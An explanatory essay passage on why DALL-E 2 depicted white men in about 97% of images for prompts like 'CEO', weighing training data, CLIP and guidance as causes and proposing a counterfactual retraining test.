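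Offert and Phan think critics have concentrated too much on datasets and should examine the model, so they don't treat the 97% simply as evidence of a gap in the dataset. DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP to link words with images, and they argue that it rebuilds concepts such as "lawyer" in its own form from CLIP's lists of numbers. Whiteness persists so strongly through this process that OpenAI resorted to hidden keywords to interrupt it. Offert and Phan also reject the word "bias" because it suggests an error, when the model accurately reproduces the whiteness of Western visual culture. They doubt that anyone can still inspect the largest datasets, since people search the LAION collection, for example, with a tool that runs on CLIP.

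Baio's signs are strong evidence for the hidden keywords, since it is hard to see where else the words could have come from. They also show that generated pictures can be a misleading guide to the training data. Someone who saw only pictures made after the announcement might have concluded that OpenAI had trained the model on a more diverse collection.

The 97% figure shows that the system had a strong default for certain prompts, but not where that default came from. Perhaps 97% of the training pictures with such captions showed white men. Perhaps 80% did, and guidance raised the share in the generated images. CLIP may also have linked the word "CEO" with white men before the generator drew anything. Offert and Phan's argument for examining the model is a reason to take the second and third explanations seriously, but they didn't test them against the first. The keywords also show that the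 model could depict other people when the prompt asked for them, though its default persisted when the prompt left race and gender open.

A counterfactual test could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would take an open model with a similar design and known training data, balance the race and gender of the people in its training pictures of bosses, retrain it, and generate pictures from the same prompts and noise as before. CLIP is trained on its own set of images, so they would have to rebalance that set separately.

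| What the researchers change | Result that would point to it as a cause |
|---|---|
| The generator's training images | The share of white men falls although CLIP stays the same |
| CLIP's training images | The share falls although the generator's images stay the same |
| Strength of guidance | The share falls toward the proportion in the training data |

If the share stayed near 97% after both collections were balanced, the cause might be pictures of other subjects, such as politicians or men in suits. Making the model forget a group of images, as GUDA does, would take less computation than retraining it to test each possibility. But for artistic styles, GUDA agreed with its reference less than half the time, so at least one of the results would need to be checked against a model trained from scratch without the removed images.
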